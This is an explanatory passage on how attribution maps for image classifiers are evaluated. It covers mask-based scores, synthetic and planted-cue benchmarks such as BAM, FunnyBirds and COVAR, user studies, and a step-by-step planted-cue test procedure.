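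### When a high score goes to the wrong map

Most people who compute these scores use them the other way round, taking it for granted that the classifier uses the object and grading the method. There are four possible combinations:

| | Classifier uses the zebra | Classifier uses the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Map highlights the zebra | Faithful map, high score | Unfaithful map, high score |
| Map highlights the grass | Unfaithful map, low score | Faithful map, low score |

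The scores in the right-hand column are reversed, so a method that always highlights animals would score higher than a faithful one. A program that outlines zebras without running the classifier would get full marks in both columns.

Real classifiers often use both the object and the background, and then the highest score still goes to the wrong map. In the hypothetical test with four sets of pictures, the Shapley values were 67.5 points for the zebra and 27.5 for the grass, so a map that matches them puts 71% of the credit inside the zebra's outline. A map that puts 100% inside would score higher, even though it leaves out the grass.

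In two typical failures that Zhang and colleagues list for their own method, the map for "sink" highlighted the tap and the map for "skis" highlighted the ski poles. They explain that these things often occur together, which suggests that the network had learned to use the tap to recognize sinks. If so, the map was faithful, but the pointing game counted it as a miss. Elsewhere in the same paper, a map for "father" concentrates on a child, and the researchers treat this as a discovery about what the classifier has learned. In the opposite case, from *Lost in Context* (2024), a mask score would count the map for one photograph as a success because the attribution falls on a sofa, although the lakeside setting influences the prediction.

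For some classes, the object may matter little to the prediction. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examines class predictions for separate patches of an image. For several ImageNet classes, background patches still activated the class at a rate near 100% when the object was covered, in every network design compared. These classes include basketballs, apparently because of the players and the court, and bearskin hats, because of the uniforms.

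### Simulations with a known answer

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) use the example of a baseball bat in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. A classifier may recognise the bat itself, or it may predict "bat" when it detects a hitter and a glove. It can be highly accurate either way, but a mask of the bat is the right standard for scoring the attribution map only if the classifier recognises the bat. The paper concludes that the usual pointing-game evaluations conflate whether the explanation is correct with whether the classifier is correct.

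The researchers therefore built a task where they could control what the classifier used. Each image is 64 pixels square and black, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which makes 12 possible combinations. They labelled each combination by a rule, trained a network and checked its answers on new images of each combination, so they knew which objects mattered. In one simple rule, the answer is 1 whenever the large box is present. In one of the complex rules, the large box decides the answer if the small box is present, and otherwise the letter decides.

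They tested ten attribution methods on seven such rules, counting a success when more than half of the attribution fell on the objects that mattered. For the two simple rules, six methods passed on average and four, including the gradient map, did not. But adding an irrelevant object to the picture shifted attribution away from the relevant one, even though the classifier's rule had not changed. For the five complex rules, the average share on relevant objects was mostly below half, and many methods gave more attribution to irrelevant objects than to relevant ones. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

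With photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst results were far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

The pass mark is strict because the boxes are small. The large box covers 2.4% of the image and the small one 0.4%, so a method that produces broad blobs could centre them perfectly and still fail. The complex rules also sometimes depend on a box being absent, which highlighted pixels can't show. Neither point explains why attribution shifted to irrelevant objects. That shift is the more worrying result for anyone explaining photographs that contain several objects.

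In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) accept that an object's outline can't serve as ground truth for ordinary photographs, giving the example of a bird species that is always photographed against trees. To remove the connection between class and background, they placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They used the same range of scenes for every class and different scenes for testing. Their networks still reached about 99% accuracy, so the scene can't have been revealing the class.

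Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background in these images as an error, which is slightly too strict. An empty circle is visible only by its contrast with its surroundings, so a network may need both sides of the edge. Attribution to a distant part of the scene is still hard to justify, and the outline is a much better standard for scoring a map on these images than on a photograph of a zebra.

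Domeniconi and colleagues used the outlines to grade other scores. One popular score, Average Drop, measures how much confidence the network loses when the image is multiplied by the map. They tested it on a fake map with 0.5 at every pixel but two, which does little more than darken the image, and the fake map scored about as well as real maps. Of all the scores they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the outlines.

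### A low score can come from a good classifier

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested the common belief that when a classifier works properly, its attribution falls on the object. They generated six image datasets of German traffic signs in 82 classes. In three datasets, each sign appeared where the traffic code makes it most likely, for example a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the other three, the surroundings were random. They trained three networks on each dataset and used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Grad-CAM to compute the share of attribution on the sign.

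Correlated backgrounds slightly lowered the share of attribution on the sign in most comparisons. For the largest network and signs seen from the front, Kernel SHAP placed 65.9% of the attribution on the sign when the network was trained on random surroundings and 63.3% when it was trained on typical ones. The classifiers' performance hardly dropped. The network trained on typical surroundings scored 99.89% on new images of the same kind and 99.80% on signs in random surroundings.

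The variety of signs affected the score more than their surroundings did. When the training images showed signs from moderate angles, typical surroundings lowered the same network's share of attribution inside triangular test signs by 3.4 points. Training it on triangular signs alone, instead of all shapes, raised the share by 7.4 points. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to use the boundary between sign and background to sort mixed shapes. The triangles-only network also had fewer classes to tell apart, 25 instead of 82, which may be part of the reason. Under either explanation, attribution just outside the edge of a sign would lower the score even if the network didn't use the scenery as a cue.

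The two attribution methods even disagreed about which network put more credit on the sign. These are the shares after training on frontal signs in random surroundings:

| | Kernel SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 81.5% |

The choice of software changes which network scores as "healthier". Resolution also affects the score, since Kernel SHAP's shares fell when the researchers divided the image into smaller squares.

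It therefore makes sense to measure how much the classifier relies on the object before grading any map against the object's outline. The mammogram audit fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the classifier's score drops. To allow for damage from the editing, it then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The comparison works because lesions are small. A zebra that fills 40% of the frame leaves no room for comparison regions, so the four-way test with new backgrounds is more practical there.

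Covering the object with a plain shape is riskier. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* describes a photograph of a garden spider on its web. After an editing program removed the spider, the network correctly labelled the remaining patches "spider web". When the researchers then covered the place where the spider had been, the network labelled the surrounding patches "garden spider".

### Using masks to sort a classifier's errors

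Masks are more useful when there is independent reason to trust the maps, because they can then help show which of a classifier's errors come from the object and which from the background. *Concept Regions Matter* uses them this way for CLIP, whose drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal's uncommon settings had seemed to measure its reliance on the background.

Its attribution method, called CCI, starts from the way that CLIP processes a picture. The main version tested divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and computes a vector for each. CCI sorts the patches into seven groups with similar vectors, so that a zebra photograph might yield groups for hide, grass and sky. It then blocks one group at a time, so that the rest of the network can't draw on it, and records how far the match between the image and the class name falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity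 with group $k$ blocked, the group's weight is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Every patch in the group gets that weight. Blocking patches inside the network avoids having to choose a fill colour. The paper describes blocking them in every layer, but its supplement describes blocking them only in the last block of layers. The difference matters because the layers before the last block may already have copied information about the grass into the zebra's patches.

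The evidence for CCI comes mainly from Deletion and Insertion tests. When the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noise, CLIP's accuracy averaged 18% over the steps of the test with CCI's ranking, 25% with the next best method's and 34% with Grad-CAM's. CCI's lead is substantial, but the ranking of methods on Deletion can change with what replaces the pixels. The researchers also asked 41 people which map best highlighted the features of the class, and they chose CCI's 91.2% of the time. Their choices reflect what people expect a map to look like, so this test has the same weakness as mask scores.

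One comparison relies on the opposite assumption, that more attention on the background is better. On misclassified Waterbirds images, CCI put 16% of its attention on the background and a rival method put 4%, and the supplement counts this in CCI's favour. That would be right if the background caused those errors, but the maps were supposed to help establish whether it did.

To sort the errors, the researchers computed each map for CLIP's wrong answer and compared the map's overlap with the object to its overlap with the background. A segmentation program drew the masks, which closely matched existing outlines for 12,419 ImageNet photographs (an average intersection over union of 0.93). The researchers prompted the program for the named class and for "foreground objects", so a bucket next to the animal counts as foreground. Their scheme therefore counts an error caused by the bucket as object-driven,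 whereas this reference would treat the bucket as background. A language model, GPT-4o, then judged from the two class names whether the right and wrong classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

On CounterAnimal, 6.7% of CLIP's errors were driven by the background and 60.4% were confusions between similar-looking classes. On ImageNet, the figures were 9.1% and 46.6%. Multiplying the background's share by the error rate in each half of CounterAnimal gives a background-driven error rate of 2.0% for photographs in common settings and 3.4% for those in uncommon ones. By this count, these errors explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in accuracy between the halves.

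### COVAR

COVAR takes 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and places the object in each photograph on 20 new backgrounds, making 33,000 images. It then alters each of these in 11 ways: four changes of scale, two new viewpoints, two flips, a rotation, a crop and a shift. The whole set has 396,000 images.

These are some of the results for the main CLIP model. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background's share of the errors.

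| | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| New background, upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| New background, new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

New viewpoints and smaller objects lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but only smaller objects greatly raised the background's share of the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* concludes that errors from new viewpoints mostly reflect a general lack of robustness. That seems fair, though the background still accounted for more errors under new viewpoints, since its share held steady while the total grew, as the last column shows.

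A uniform map, which carries no information, overlaps more with the background than with the object whenever the object covers less than half of the picture. Shrinking the object therefore causes more errors to be attributed to the background even if CLIP's behaviour stays the same. This may explain some of the rise from 15.6% to 33.9% for small objects. An increase is probably real, because Fatima and colleagues found, without using maps, that changing the background does much more damage when the object is small.

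The same doubt applies to a comparison of two CLIP models trained on the same data. With small objects, the background-driven share was 30.5% for the model with 16-pixel-wide patches and 50.7% for the one with 32-pixel-wide patches. The researchers suggest that finer patches reduce reliance on the background, but larger patches also make coarser maps, which inevitably spill from a small object onto its surroundings.

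CLIP was fairly robust at recognizing zebras. Its accuracy fell by almost 30% when the zebras were small, but by about 5% on average across the other alterations.

Errors sorted by whether the map highlights the object or the background are best treated as images to test. In one COVAR picture, CLIP labelled a small African elephant near a railway track as a freight car, and the map highlighted the surroundings. Replacing the track with grassland would show whether it caused the error. Replacing the backgrounds in a few dozen images from each group would test the sorting as a whole. If the sorting is right, CLIP should then label more images correctly in the group where the maps highlighted the background.

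## Testing attribution methods on classifiers with a known cue

Comparing an attribution map with an object's outline is a fair test only if the classifier uses the object. Researchers can avoid that assumption by training the classifier themselves on images designed so that they know what it will learn. Kim and colleagues did this with white letters and boxes. Other groups have used photographs and X-rays, often with a planted cue, a feature that experimenters add to the training images of one class so that the classifier learns to use it.

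### The same pictures with two sets of labels

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset called BAM by pasting ten kinds of object from COCO, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. Each object is a third to a half the size of the scene image and is placed in a random position. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene 1,000 times, which makes 100,000 images in which the scene can't be predicted from the object. Yang and Kim left out any scene photograph that already contained one of the ten kinds of object.

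They then trained two ResNet-50 networks on these images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. To check what each network used, they removed one part of the image at a time:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each network's accuracy falls to chance (10% for ten classes) without the part it was trained to name, whether object or scene, and rises slightly without the other part. Removing the object is unusually clean here because the original scene photograph shows what was behind it, so there is no need to choose a fill colour.

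The scene network's confidence rose in most images when the object was removed, presumably because more of the scene was visible. Objects therefore have some effect on this network, so the known answer is relative. A dog is far more important to the object network than to the scene network, and less important to the scene network than the patch of bamboo it hides.

### Model contrast score and input dependence rate

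Yang and Kim turned these two comparisons into scores. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and take $g(f,x)$, the average attribution of the pixels in the object's region for network $f$ and image $x$. $G(f)$ is the average of $g$ over images that the network classifies correctly. The model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

If a method gives objects an average attribution of 0.5 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, its score is the difference, 0.3. A method that highlights dogs regardless of what the network does scores about zero, and so does a blank map.

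The input dependence rate needs only the scene network. It compares each image with the same scene before anyone pasted an object onto it:

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,g(f_{\text{scene}}, x_{\text{with object}}) < g(f_{\text{scene}}, x_{\text{without object}})\,\bigr]$$

The rate is the share of images in which the region gets less attribution when it shows a dog than when it shows the original bamboo. Random regions give a rate of about 50%. A method with a rate of 70% assigns more attribution to the dog than to the more useful scenery in 30% of images.

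A third score, the input independence rate, works on any network. A search program adjusts a patch that looks like a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changes any of the class scores, while keeping it recognizable as a dog. The rate is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the attribution of the region it covers by no more than 10%.

| Score | Best methods | Other results |
|---|---|---|
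| Model contrast | TCAV, closely followed by Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad came next |
| Input dependence | Grad-CAM and the gradient map | TCAV doesn't apply |
| Input independence | Grad-CAM and the gradient map | Most others gave the patch much more attribution in over 80% of images |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. TCAV scores how sensitive a class is to a concept such as "dog", so it produces no map for a single image to compare.

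The gradient map's results show why one score isn't enough to judge a method. It rarely highlighted a dog that the network ignored, but it also changed little between the network that used dogs and the one that didn't. Integrated Gradients did poorly with the patch, probably because it multiplies gradients by the image, so conspicuous features tend to show up in its map. Grad-CAM did well throughout, though BAM's large objects suit its coarse grid.

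In a further experiment, Yang and Kim used the dog as a planted cue. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. They tested each network on bamboo forests, a class that always had dogs in training, and measured how much accuracy fell without the dog. It fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had dogs in training, and by at most 2 when seven or more did.

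Yang and Kim describe the dog's importance as declining as more classes share it, but these figures look more like a single sharp drop. Grad-CAM maps and TCAV scores followed the accuracy loss most closely. Because of the sharp drop, however, a method could do well here by separating strong reliance from almost none, without being able to rank the degrees in between. The experiment is also relevant to backgrounds such as grass behind zebras, since a cue shared by six of the ten classes still mattered, perhaps because it ruled out the other four.

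Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that BAM compares networks, so it can't grade a single explanation by itself. A high contrast score shows that a method responds to a change in what the network uses, but it doesn't show that any one map divides credit correctly among the parts of the image.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

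The main networks in BAM were trained on images of every object on every scene. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) instead made the background fully predict the label. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them.

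The network could classify the images from the scene alone, but it may also have learned to recognize the animals. Only images where the two conflict, such as a bird on bamboo, would show which one it relies on. The researchers' strict reference map attributes the prediction entirely to the background, so its accuracy depends on the answer.

They compared maps with references by structural similarity, which looks at brightness, contrast and pattern and gives 1 for identical images. They also used a looser reference: the strict one multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. Here are seven of the 15 methods, averaged over 190 images:

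| Method | Strict reference | Looser reference |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient map | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the looser reference, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a background cue. These scores are weak support for that conclusion because each reference comes partly from the method being graded. High scores mainly show that a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal in front of it. An edge filter would trace the same bamboo stalks in both pictures, so it might score well even though it doesn't use the classifier.

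VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, scores highest on one reference and second lowest on the other. This is probably because VarGrad, like SmoothGrad squared, involves squaring, which leaves a few bright pixels on a nearly black map. Such a map closely matches a reference that is also nearly black, but not one in which the whole background is white. VarGrad's low strict score therefore doesn't prove that it attributes the classification to the animal.

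The other 13 methods scored 0.44 to 0.70 on the strict reference, and random noise scored almost zero. This is better evidence that the methods' maps reflected the background, but it would be more convincing if compared with the scores for a network that didn't use the background.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's predictions and one kind of map, for four breeds at a time. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

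| Classifier | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the classifier relied on the background, the rating fell by two points with two of the methods but didn't fall with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but ratings for the background-reliant classifier varied widely, and some participants still recommended it.

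They rejected the mislabelled classifier more firmly, mostly because of its predictions. When a classifier relies on the background, its predictions don't reveal the problem as long as the photographs match its training data.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In the husky and wolf experiment, the classifier's two visible mistakes gave people a hint about the snow. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help when the user has no idea what the cue might be. They planted three kinds of cue, each paired with a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blur over the background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

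Before computing any explanation, they measured each network's reliance with a spurious score. If $c$ is the class that the cue went with in training, then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\bigr)$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue. Suppose the tag went with "zebra". A tester would take 200 untagged photographs that the classifier doesn't label "zebra" and add the tag to each. If 180 of the labels change to "zebra", the score is 0.9.

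The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

These thresholds make the comparison clean but exclude the classifiers that fall between them. A zebra classifier that uses both stripes and grass would probably be excluded, since adding grass behind a horse might rarely change its answer. Newer test networks could cover these cases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, including reliance on background context, each with adjustable strength. Testers could lower the strength until an explanation method misses the cue.

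With faulty and normal networks available, Adebayo and colleagues defined their measures as comparisons between maps:

| Measure | Map being judged | Compared with | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Faulty network, cue present | Reference showing only the cue | The map shows the cue |
| Cause for concern | Faulty network, cue absent | Normal network, cue absent | The user gets no warning |
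| False alarm | Normal network, cue present | Faulty network, cue present | A normal network looks faulty |
| False alarm against the reference | Normal network, cue present | Reference showing only the cue | A normal network looks faulty |

The concern in "cause for concern" is about the explanation method, though the name is easy to misread. A high value means that the faulty network's maps look harmless.

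### Normal networks also matched the "cue" answer

These are the structural similarities for dog breeds with the planted tag. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

| | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network against the reference | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
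| Normal network against the reference | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal, tag present | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Faulty against normal, tag absent | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The maps match the tag almost as well when the network ignores it (second row) as when the network uses it (top row), and the gradient map matches it better. The high scores in the top row are therefore weak evidence that the four methods detect what a network relies on. Guided Backpropagation has the highest detection score, but it also has the highest false-alarm scores.

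The methods did better on X-rays. The faulty network scored higher than the normal one by 0.09 to 0.21 on hands and 0.01 to 0.13 on knees, depending on the method. But the normal networks scored 0.41 to 0.63, so someone without a second network for comparison would struggle to interpret a score in that range.

Structural similarity may exaggerate the false alarms. A reference for a small tag is almost entirely black, so any map that is almost entirely dark will resemble it, wherever the map's few bright pixels are. The normal network's score of 0.76 therefore doesn't establish that its map highlighted the tag. The score still can't be used to tell the two networks apart. BAM's dog-shaped patch is separate evidence for the researchers' suspicion, since most methods highlighted it although it had almost no effect on the output.

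The bottom row is harder to interpret. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, so for three of the methods the faulty network's maps of untagged dogs did look different from the normal network's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that such maps don't reveal an unknown cue. That seems right in practice, because an auditor usually has only one network, and a difference on untagged dogs doesn't indicate a tag. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the tag without knowing how much maps differ between two normal networks trained from different random starting values.

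None of the four methods revealed that the classifier relied on background blur, even to a tester who knew about the blur. An attribution map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but a highlighted background could mean that the classifier uses the blur, the scenery or the colour. Similarly, if a map for a zebra classifier highlights the grass, it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the grass's texture, its colour or the kind of light found on open plains.

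### Telling people about the cue

The 2022 study included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group about possible cues but not the other. Participants again rated classifiers from 1 to 5, this time with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence functions or no explanation. Influence functions pick out the training images that most affect the classifier's error on a given test image. The table gives median ratings.

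| | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who didn't know about the cue, no explanation brought the faulty network's median rating below 3, which Adebayo and colleagues read as a failure to reject the network. The explanations did have some effect, since people who saw none gave it a 4. The lower rating hardly counts as detection for influence functions, though, because the people who saw those gave every network a 3.

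Only people who had TCAV scores and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. They also rated the normal network lower than the uninformed group did. With TCAV, the gap between the two networks was one point in both groups. The warning may therefore have made people stricter in general without making them better at telling the networks apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

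SmoothGrad users gave the same median ratings whether or not they knew about the tag. This is surprising, because someone looking for a tag should more easily notice when a map highlights it. It suggests that the maps were ambiguous, and the high scores of the normal networks are consistent with that.

Based on its results, the study recommends checking for a suspected cue by computing attribution maps for the class associated with the cue, on images that contain it. A map of an untagged X-ray, or a map for a different class, is unlikely to reveal a tag.

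### A marker that always appears in the same corner

The results on false alarms were more encouraging in Birchfield's cats-and-cars demonstration. Birchfield trained one network that learned to rely on the white square and another on the same photographs without squares. The table shows how often the point with the highest attribution in each map fell on the square, or on the square's usual position when there was no square.

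| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

The square is 5 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide, so it covers only 2.4% of the picture. The hottest point would rarely land there by chance. Adding the square lowered the accuracy of the network trained without it only from 86.5% to 83.5%, as it should for a normal network.

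The gradient map had no false alarms here, whereas in the 2022 dog-breed test a normal network's map matched the "cue" answer better than a faulty network's did. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Scoring only the hottest point gives no credit for dark areas elsewhere, but it also misses any fainter heat on the square. A conspicuous white square in a two-class task may also be an easier case.

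The last row suggests that images without the cue can sometimes alert auditors to a problem. If the heatmaps highlighted an empty corner in many photographs, most auditors would investigate. The highlighting may well be faithful, since this network uses an empty corner as evidence for "cat".

This kind of warning depends on the cue being in the same place in every image. Grass is usually in the lower part of a photograph, but its exact position varies, and a hospital tag may be in different places on different X-rays. Repeating the demonstration with the square in random positions would show how much of the 92% remains.

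### FunnyBirds: removing one part at a time

Planted-cue tests check whether a map finds one decisive feature. Classifiers combine many features in ordinary photographs, so a map should also rank them correctly. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests this with computer-drawn birds. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, out of 2,592 possible. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random objects in the background and varying light and viewpoint.

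The drawing program can leave out any part of a bird and show exactly what was behind it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak isn't unusual input for the network. This avoids a problem with most tests that use altered photographs, which is that the network may be reacting to the alteration itself.

To grade a method, Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and record how far the score for the correct species falls. They then compare the ranking of the parts by these drops with their ranking by attribution:

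$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$. A method that always ranks the parts correctly scores 1, and one whose ranking is unrelated to the drops scores about 0.5. The researchers also report the network's background independence, the share of background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%.

The researchers tested 24 combinations of method and network. Every method was weak at ranking the parts, even the methods that were good at finding which parts mattered. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any of the three standard networks, but the order of the methods differed between networks. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM tended to miss relevant parts, and the researchers suspect this is because the parts are small. Grad-CAM's success in BAM may therefore not carry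 over to small objects or cues, such as a distant zebra or a fence post.

One network in the comparison, ProtoPNet, explains its predictions by matching patches of a test image to patches from the training images. In 26.3% of the cases examined, the patch it selected from the test image didn't overlap any of the bird's parts.

Removing one part at a time understates the importance of parts that can substitute for each other, as with the zebra and the grass. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a simplification. Their backgrounds are also random, so a network has no reason to use them. When they tried real background photographs, the networks learned to ignore them, with little effect on the results. FunnyBirds is therefore a good test of how a method ranks the parts of an object, but testing background cues would require correlating the background objects with certain species.

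Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the same birds into white silhouettes on black and tested six attribution methods on a ResNet-50. One score measures how closely a method's attributions match the known ones, and a perfect match scores 1. Another measures how well the map separates relevant areas from randomly chosen ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Match with the known division | Separation of relevant areas |
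|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Gradient map | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |

LIME scores best when a test measures only whether the attribution falls on the bird, but worst when the test measures how the credit is divided among the bird's parts. The researchers explain that LIME and Kernel SHAP used a segmentation program that separated the bird from the background before the explanation began. Both methods therefore gave the background little credit, but they still divided the credit wrongly within the bird.

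The scores varied widely between images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation of the first score was 0.43, larger than its mean. Kernel SHAP was run with only 25 samples per image, so better settings might have improved its result.

### Do the results hold for vision transformers?

Most of the evidence from planted cues comes from convolutional networks, while many current classifiers are vision transformers. FunnyBirds included one, and Grad-CAM seemed to work less well on it than on the convolutional networks. Methods designed for transformers, including attention rollout, did better. A transformer's layers mix information between image patches according to attention weights, and rollout multiplies these weights across layers to trace how much each patch contributed to the output. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so it can't show why the model predicted "zebra"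 rather than "gazelle".

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, seven of them transformer variants. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks didn't reliably predict their rankings on transformers. Grad-CAM and a closely related method scored best at hitting the object's bounding box on most of the networks, but tests against detailed object outlines showed that this was largely because the box test was too easy. Small changes to the image also easily disturbed the two methods' maps on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other. Attention rollout was stable but located objects poorly.

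*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found an even larger gap between the two methods on factory inspection images, using the Deletion test, where lower scores are better. On a small vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random ranking (0.480), while attention rollout scored 0.221. Grad-CAM did just as poorly on convolutional networks in the same study, scoring 0.495 to 0.525, so the images or the test may be responsible rather than the transformer. The test is a plausible cause because Deletion results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

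These 2026 studies show that a method's record on convolutional networks is a poor guide to how it will perform on transformers. Neither study planted a cue, so they don't show which methods would detect a transformer's reliance on grass. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes a technique for this purpose, but acknowledges that its scores have not been validated against known cues. Anyone who has to explain a transformer's answers should run a planted-cue test on the same architecture.

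### Running the test on one's own data

The test takes two or more extra training runs, plus a few hundred images that nobody has used for training.

1. Choose a cue that resembles the suspected one in size, visibility and position. A white square in the corner is a reasonable stand-in for a watermark but a poor one for grass. For grass, paste the animals onto new backgrounds, and paste every class so that the marks of editing don't give the label away.

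2. Train a network on images in which the cue goes with one class. Train a second network of the same design on images in which the cue appears equally often in every class. The second network has then seen the cue and has no reason to use it, which makes it a fairer comparison than a network that has never met the cue. If possible, train another copy of the second network from a different random start, to see how much maps vary anyway.

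3. Measure reliance before looking at any map. Add the cue to images of other classes and compute the spurious score, then remove it from images of its own class and record the loss of accuracy. The thresholds of 0.85 and 0.1 are sensible for a first test. Networks with intermediate scores are worth keeping for a second, harder one.

4. Compute maps with and without the cue for both networks, always for the class that the cue goes with. Use the settings planned for the real classifier, including the baseline and the division into regions.

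5. For each image with the cue, compare the share of attribution on the cue's region between the two networks. If the faulty network has the larger share in only about half of the images, the method can't tell the networks apart. Put an edge filter through the same comparison. It gives both networks identical maps, so any apparent success points to a mistake in the procedure.

6. Set a threshold for "this map shows the cue" on half of the images, and use the other half to count detections and false alarms.

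7. If people will be reading the maps, give them maps from both networks without saying which is which. Include a group that sees only the predictions, and tell some participants about the cue but not others.

False alarms deserve as much attention as detections, because most classifiers under audit may not rely on the cue. Suppose 10 out of 100 classifiers rely on it, and a method flags 90% of those and 60% of the rest. The method will flag 9 classifiers that rely on the cue and 54 that don't, so only one in seven flagged classifiers will rely on it. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead, the method would flag the same 9 classifiers and only 4 or 5 others, so about two-thirds of the flagged classifiers would rely on the cue.

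## Concept explanations and the zebra-stripes example

Attribution maps show which part of an image a classifier used, but not which property of that part. To produce a concept explanation, someone names a property, such as "striped", collects photographs that illustrate it and measures how the classifier responds to it. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which did comparatively well in the tests with planted cues. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and used the zebra as their opening example.

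### From photographs of stripes to a score

The method needs a trained network, some photographs of zebras and two sets of example photographs, one of striped things and one of random things. The examples don't have to come from the network's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from a web search were enough.

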